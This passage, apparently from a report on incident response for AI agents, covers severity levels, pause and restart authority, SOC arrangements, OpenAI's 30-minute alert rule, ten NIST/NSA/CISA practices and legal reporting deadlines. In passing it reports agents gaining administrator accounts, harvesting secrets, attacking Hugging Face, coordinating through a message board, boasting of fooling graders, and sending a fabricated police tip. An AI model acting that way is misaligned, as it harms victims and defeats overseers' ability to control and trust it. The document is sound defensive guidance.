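| 2 | An agent reads files that its task probably does not need | The first responder | Hold any risky next step, such as a payment or a deletion |
| 3 | An agent reads credentials for a live system, or gets out of its test environment | The first responder and a specialist | Pause the agent unless someone can show that its task allowed this |
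| 4 | An agent enters another company's systems or disables monitoring | The same people, plus the incident leader, a lawyer and an executive | Software pauses the agent, and others like it, before anyone answers |

The levels depend on what the agent did and what it could reach. They leave out the cause because, when an alert arrives at night, nobody is likely to know whether an attacker, a bad setting or the model itself caused the agent's behaviour.

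The first responder is whoever is on duty when the alert arrives. This person checks whether the activity happened, limits the damage and calls for help. The specialist on call knows the agents well enough to read a transcript and judge whether the behaviour is odd. In a small company, the specialist could be the engineer who runs the agents.

Serious cases also need an incident leader, one named person who assigns the work, settles disagreements and keeps the case record. Making sure everyone knows who the leader is before the alert arrives matters more than choosing the most senior person present or the one who knows most about AI.

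Decision rights are the rules on who may do what. Pausing one agent, isolating a payroll server and telling a regulator are different decisions with different consequences, and it would be odd to give the same person authority over all three. The authority to restart should be covered by a separate rule, because a restart usually happens under less time pressure than a pause, and a mistake can undo the whole response, as it did at OpenAI on July 7.

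### OpenAI's rules after July

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI connected the monitors that read its agents' reasoning to a system that is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

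SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, but OpenAI calls it "expected", which leaves more room for someone to decide against it.

If a notification took the full 30 minutes and the teams then used their full 30 minutes, an agent could keep working for an hour. Stopping the agents within an hour would have been fast enough on July 19, when they read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, but too slow on June 26, when agents gave themselves two administrator accounts within 22 minutes.

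In the fastest cases, software has to stop the agent before people finish discussing what to do, as OpenAI's planned automatic pause would. The 30-minute rule is of little use when nobody is on call, and in October OpenAI's round-the-clock paging did not yet cover evaluations.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. The port-sweep alert in June was accurate, but responders let the test continue after tracing the activity to it. The new rule would have required them to pause the test if "false" means that the activity didn't happen or that the agents had permission for it. Responders who took "false" to mean that the source was known could let such a test continue again. A company that copies OpenAI's rule should define "false".

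OpenAI concluded that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that the response may need people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour). It is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will have four parts:

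- Severity levels that determine when staff must escalate. The behaviours they cover will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls.
- A procedure for triaging and escalating misaligned behaviour, whether software or an employee notices it.
- A more specific list of the teams that must take part.
- Decision rights for pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, containing the damage, telling affected parties and approving the return to normal.

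OpenAI's planned protocol puts several departments under one procedure without merging them. Its first part would have covered the message board that an internal team saw in May. Its last part would settle whose decision it was in June, when the on-call staff only "advised". OpenAI described the protocol as work in progress, so its report doesn't yet name the people who hold each right.

For reinforcement learning, OpenAI is setting thresholds that separate behaviour it must contain at once from behaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one. This is sensible, because a model in training misbehaves often and a company that stopped the run each time would never finish.

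### One alert at night

Suppose a company is testing an agent that looks for weaknesses in its payroll software. The written instructions let the agent use any credentials it finds in the test environment. At 02:10 on a Sunday, the agent reads a key in a configuration file there. An administrator copied the file from the live payroll system months ago, and the key still works on that system. The agent has not used it yet.

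The instructions arguably allow this, since the key was in the test environment, but whoever wrote them presumably didn't expect a live key there. The company's security software raises an alert because a program has read a sensitive file.

In an integrated arrangement, the SOC analyst on shift sees the alert and can open both the telemetry and the transcript. Nobody has to hand the case over, and the SOC's incident leader decides whether to pause the agent. However, the analyst lacks experience with agents and doesn't know what the test's owner intended. The main danger is that the analyst sees the words "security test" and closes the case, as analysts often do with human penetration testers.

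With co-location, the SOC analyst again sees the alert first but cannot open the transcript, so the analyst calls the AI specialist, who joins the case from home. Both stay on the case, so there is no handover. The specialist may notice that the agent has written about trying the key "on other hosts", which a tired analyst could easily skip. The leader named in the shared procedure decides whether to stop the agent. If the procedure doesn't name one, the specialist may assume the SOC is dealing with the key while the SOC assumes the specialist is dealing with the agent.

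Responding takes longer when the AI SOC is separate from the enterprise SOC. The alert comes from telemetry, so it reaches the enterprise SOC, which has no transcript and no authority to pause the agent. The enterprise SOC passes the case to the AI SOC. The AI SOC can see what the agent wrote but not whether anyone has used the key on the live system, so it asks the enterprise SOC to check. The AI SOC's duty manager decides whether to pause the agent only after the enterprise SOC replies. The AI SOC also has to ask the enterprise SOC to cancel the key.

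| | Integrated | Co-located | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert first | The SOC analyst on shift | The SOC analyst on shift | The SOC analyst on shift |
| What that person lacks | Experience of agents, and the test's purpose | The transcript, until the specialist joins | The transcript, and authority to pause the agent |
| Handovers before the decision | None | None, but one call to a specialist | Three |
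| Who decides | The SOC's incident leader | The leader named in the shared procedure | The AI SOC's duty manager |

If each handover takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the separate arrangement uses 30 minutes before anyone makes a decision. That is all the time OpenAI allows its teams. Separation is slowest when one team must act on a sign of trouble that first appears in the other team's records. If the AI SOC's own monitor had noticed the agent's plan to use the key, the AI SOC could have paused the agent at once and made a single request to the SOC to cancel the key.

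Responders would not know what the test's owner intended under any of the three arrangements, so the company could attach the test's written limits and the owner's telephone number to every alert about the agent. It could also let whoever sees the alert first pause the agent without asking. The agent would then stop within a few minutes under all three arrangements, and the handovers would take place while it was idle, which would remove most of the difference in speed between the arrangements.

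Pausing the agent isn't always enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. They suggested containing the agent by restricting its permissions, which in this case means cancelling the payroll key. An agent can also leave behind material that other agents can use. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents from a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to become administrators again. If the payroll agent has written the key into a shared folder, pausing the agent doesn't remove that copy.

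On Sunday morning the company still has to decide whether to restart the test. The owner is awake by then and can say that live systems were never part of the test. The owner can rewrite the instructions, and an administrator can replace the key and check the test environment for other live credentials. If the agent had tried the key, someone would also need to find out whether it understood that the system was live, because clearer instructions might not be enough.

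### The cost of pausing and the cost of waiting

A needless pause wastes computing time, annoys the people running the test and may delay a release. Waiting gives a harmful agent more time. A rough way to compare the two is to pause when

p × D > C

where p is the probability that the alert is genuine, D is the extra damage the agent would do if nobody paused it, and C is the cost of the pause.

Suppose stopping the payroll test until morning costs $2,000, and an agent loose in the live payroll system until morning would do $200,000 of damage. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is genuine is above 2,000 ÷ 200,000, or 1%. The first responder can be almost sure that nothing is wrong and still be right to pause. For an agent that answers customers, a night's pause might cost $50,000, so with the same potential damage the chance would have to be above 25%.

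The numbers are invented, and D is very hard to estimate in practice because most misbehaving agents do little harm while a few, like those that attacked Hugging Face, do a great deal. Still, the calculation shows why the same rule shouldn't cover every agent. Stopping a test in a sandbox usually disrupts little, so OpenAI's demand for conclusive evidence makes sense there. It would be harder to justify for an agent halfway through moving customers' accounts from one database to another.

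Companies can also make pauses less disruptive. In slides for the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment in advance. It covers what the company can isolate without breaking its live services, and the consequences of doing nothing. A first responder probably can't work this out well at night, but an engineer can do it calmly during working hours.

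Good records help for the same reason. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. At seven alerts a day, a company that pauses one agent for 30 minutes each time loses three and a half agent-hours a day. If it can't tell which agent is responsible and has to pause 200 of them, it loses 700, and managers will soon look for a way to stop the pauses.

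That reaction is the main thing the formula leaves out. Each needless pause makes the next one harder to defend, even if every decision was reasonable at the time. A company should therefore count needless pauses and use the count to improve its monitors, not to judge the people who paused the agent, or they will learn to wait before pausing it.

Late pauses can also be far larger than early ones. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. We can't know how much of the delay an earlier pause in June would have prevented.

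### When a team decides about its own test

The people who run an experiment usually know best whether an agent's behaviour is normal for it, but they also lose a week's work if the agent stops. Even an honest researcher who has promised results by Friday can easily accept a harmless explanation too soon.

Security staff have the opposite bias. They are blamed for a breach but are rarely affected by a delayed test, so a security department with sole control could pause the agent too often. These opposing biases are a reason to involve both sides in the decision.

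OpenAI's rule pages research staff as well as safety and security staff. It doesn't cover cases where the researchers are convinced that an alert is false and the security team isn't. The most natural reading is that they haven't conclusively established that the alert is false, so the activity should pause. But that reading lets either team stop a run, and a research manager with a deadline may prefer a different reading.

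A company could avoid the argument by setting different rules for pauses and restarts. Anyone on the case, including the researchers, could pause the agent, and nobody could veto the pause. The researchers would then explain what the agent was doing, and someone outside their team would decide whether the explanation justified a restart. The company would then have the researchers' knowledge without asking them to judge their own work.

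| Decision | Who could hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Anyone who answers the alert | It is quick and usually easy to reverse |
| Pause every agent that uses the same model | The incident leader | It may stop work across the company |
| Cancel a credential or isolate a live system | The enterprise SOC, after asking the system's owner if there is time | The SOC controls the accounts, and the owner knows what depends on them |
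| Notify outsiders | The incident leader and a lawyer | Deadlines and wording have legal consequences |
| Restart | A senior person outside the team that runs the agent | The team has an interest in the answer |

Senior people may also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI's executives reportedly put release dates ahead of a warning about monitoring, so escalating the decision to them would not have removed the pressure to release on time. A partial remedy is to record who approved each restart, what they knew and which risks they accepted, and to have someone with no responsibility for the release read these records regularly. This makes careless decisions harder to forget, though it can't stop a determined executive.

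### Official guidance

The general American guidance on incident response, NIST SP 800-61r3, supports much of this. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to have a policy that states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down technology. The policy should document everyone's part in incident response, and each person should have the authority their part requires. Senior leaders may keep the most consequential decisions, such as whether to shut down a critical service, for themselves. The owners of the affected systems can help set priorities.

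Nelson and colleagues also accept that a large organisation may have several incident response teams, each responsible for a different part of it. They say these teams should belong to a single coordinated entity, such as a federation, so that procedures and training are consistent and information is shared. An AI SOC could be one of those teams. This guidance fits co-location well, and it is compatible with a separate AI SOC only if the two teams coordinate in this way.

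If an outside firm runs the SOC, the contract should state what the firm is authorised to do, including whether it may switch off a service to contain an incident. Many companies will need to extend these terms to cover agents. A provider that can isolate a laptop at night but must wait until nine the next morning to pause an agent would be little help in the payroll case.

SP 800-61r3, published in April 2025, covers cybersecurity in general. NIST plans to update it for AI, and MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering two parts. The first would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The two parts resemble the division between an enterprise SOC and an AI SOC, but NIST would put both in the same guide.

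On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published more specific advice, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that only use such agents. The table summarizes all ten. The advice on the later stages is based on National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green.

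| Stage | Practices | Advice that affects escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the response where possible, and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Define what each agent may do, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
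| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials they reached |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it, and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell everyone whose systems the agents used, even if they were not the final target |

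The seventh practice would have made OpenAI's restart on July 7 much harder to approve. OpenAI had blocked the known flaw, but a replay of what the agents did in June might have drawn attention to the message board, which did not depend on any flaw. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run starts or resumes.

The agencies' advice on shutdown covers monitoring failures as well as agent misbehaviour. A company should have a rule for what happens to its agents when a monitor stops working or is tampered with. If the sensor on a test machine stops reporting at night, the first responder may have no evidence that an agent has done anything wrong. The safest rule for a high-risk test is to pause it until the sensor is working again. A company might reasonably let a low-risk agent continue for an hour or two.

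Some of the practices need both kinds of specialist. Responders should preserve model weights, checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model), logs and rejected tool calls as far as the investigation requires, and also rebuild the compromised environment. A SOC that rebuilt the machines first, as it might after an ordinary break-in, could destroy evidence that an alignment researcher wanted. National Law Review adds that recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect, which few security analysts would know how to ensure.

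The ten practices have gaps. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identity systems, which record what an agent's accounts do. Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism is fair, since unusual calls to identity systems set off OpenAI's alert on July 19. The executive also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection. Excluding it makes sense for studying misalignment, but not for deciding whom to call about an alert.

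The agencies don't recommend a particular department for any of this. An organisation could follow all ten practices with one team or two.

### Legal deadlines for telling outsiders

Some incidents also have to be reported outside the company. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body about a qualifying incident, with deadlines set by law. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

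| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases |
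| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly the same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | A serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; the EU's voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
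| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | A serious incident involving the system | 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for the gravest disruptions | The national market surveillance authority |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | October 2024, through national laws | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | An early warning in 24 hours, a notification in 72 hours and a final report a month later | The national incident response team or other authority |
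| US securities disclosure, Form 8-K | December 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges to be material | Four business days after that judgement | Investors, through a public filing |

New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026, bringing it closer to California's law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had been due that August. More changes are likely, so a company should have a lawyer check the current texts before putting deadlines like these into a procedure.

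The laws in the first three rows are aimed at developers, and most companies rent their models rather than develop them. NIS2 can apply to any company in a sector it covers, and the securities rule to any listed company, whether a burglar, a hacker or the company's own agent caused the incident. Contracts with customers may add further deadlines.

Even a developer can find it hard to tell whether an incident qualifies. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which followed from the attack on Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about fooling the automated graders, in a test designed to measure hacking. Lawyers could argue about whether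 that meets the definition, and they would need help from someone who had read the transcripts.

### Several clocks and one case record

Suppose the payroll agent does use the key and copies the records of 9,000 employees. The company is listed in the United States and provides a service in Europe that NIS2 covers. Its SOC confirms the theft at 03:00 on Sunday.

If the incident is significant under NIS2, the early warning is due by 03:00 on Monday and the fuller notification by 03:00 on Wednesday. European data protection law also gives the company 72 hours, until Wednesday, to notify the privacy regulator of a personal data breach. The deadline for the securities filing isn't set yet, because it runs from when the company judges the incident to be material. If the executives reach that judgement on Tuesday, the filing is due the following Monday. They can't delay the judgement to gain time,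 because the rule says they must decide without unreasonable delay.

The event has now triggered three deadlines, which run from two different moments that are easy to get wrong when two teams keep separate records. If the AI SOC read about the theft in the transcript on Sunday and the enterprise SOC heard of it on Monday, a regulator could well decide that the company knew on Sunday. The early warning would then already be overdue when the people responsible for sending it opened a case.

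If the two SOCs keep separate records, they can also classify the same event differently. The AI SOC might call it misalignment, treat it as a research matter and report it to nobody, while the enterprise SOC calls it a data breach. Both labels could be right, since a control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident, but the company would look careless if it reported a malfunction to one authority and an intrusion to another.

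Even with two teams, having one case record and one classification decision is much safer. The record should give the times of the first alert, of the moment a person first understood what had happened, and of each later judgement. One named person, usually the incident leader, would classify the event with a lawyer, using evidence from both teams. New evidence may change the classification, so the record should keep the earlier versions. It should also include the reason for any decision that no report is due.

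This is a stronger reason for a shared procedure than for a single team. An integrated SOC gets a shared record almost automatically. Co-located teams have one if they use the same case system in practice. A separate AI SOC can have one too, but only if its confidentiality rules let the enterprise SOC and the lawyers see enough of each case.

The records may create legal problems. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile preserving transcripts and model weights with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. It also predicts that the ten voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. Lawyers who advise on compliance have some interest in saying this, but courts do often use official guidance this way.

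### Voluntary disclosure

Once a company has met its legal duties, the agencies would also like it to share control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. They want these reports to focus on what the agents did without permission and why, since an ordinary breach report might list only the compromised systems. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want companies to publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

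In July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after learning of it, but other cases took much longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach its Gemini model had carried out in May. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

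A reporting deadline does little to shorten the last kind of delay, because it runs only from when the company finds out. The victim may well find out first, as Hugging Face did. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise organisations to set up a channel through which outsiders can report a control incident. A message sent there should open a case in the same system as any other alert and reach someone on duty at any hour. If it goes to a general inbox that the communications department reads only on weekdays, the agent could continue unchecked all weekend.
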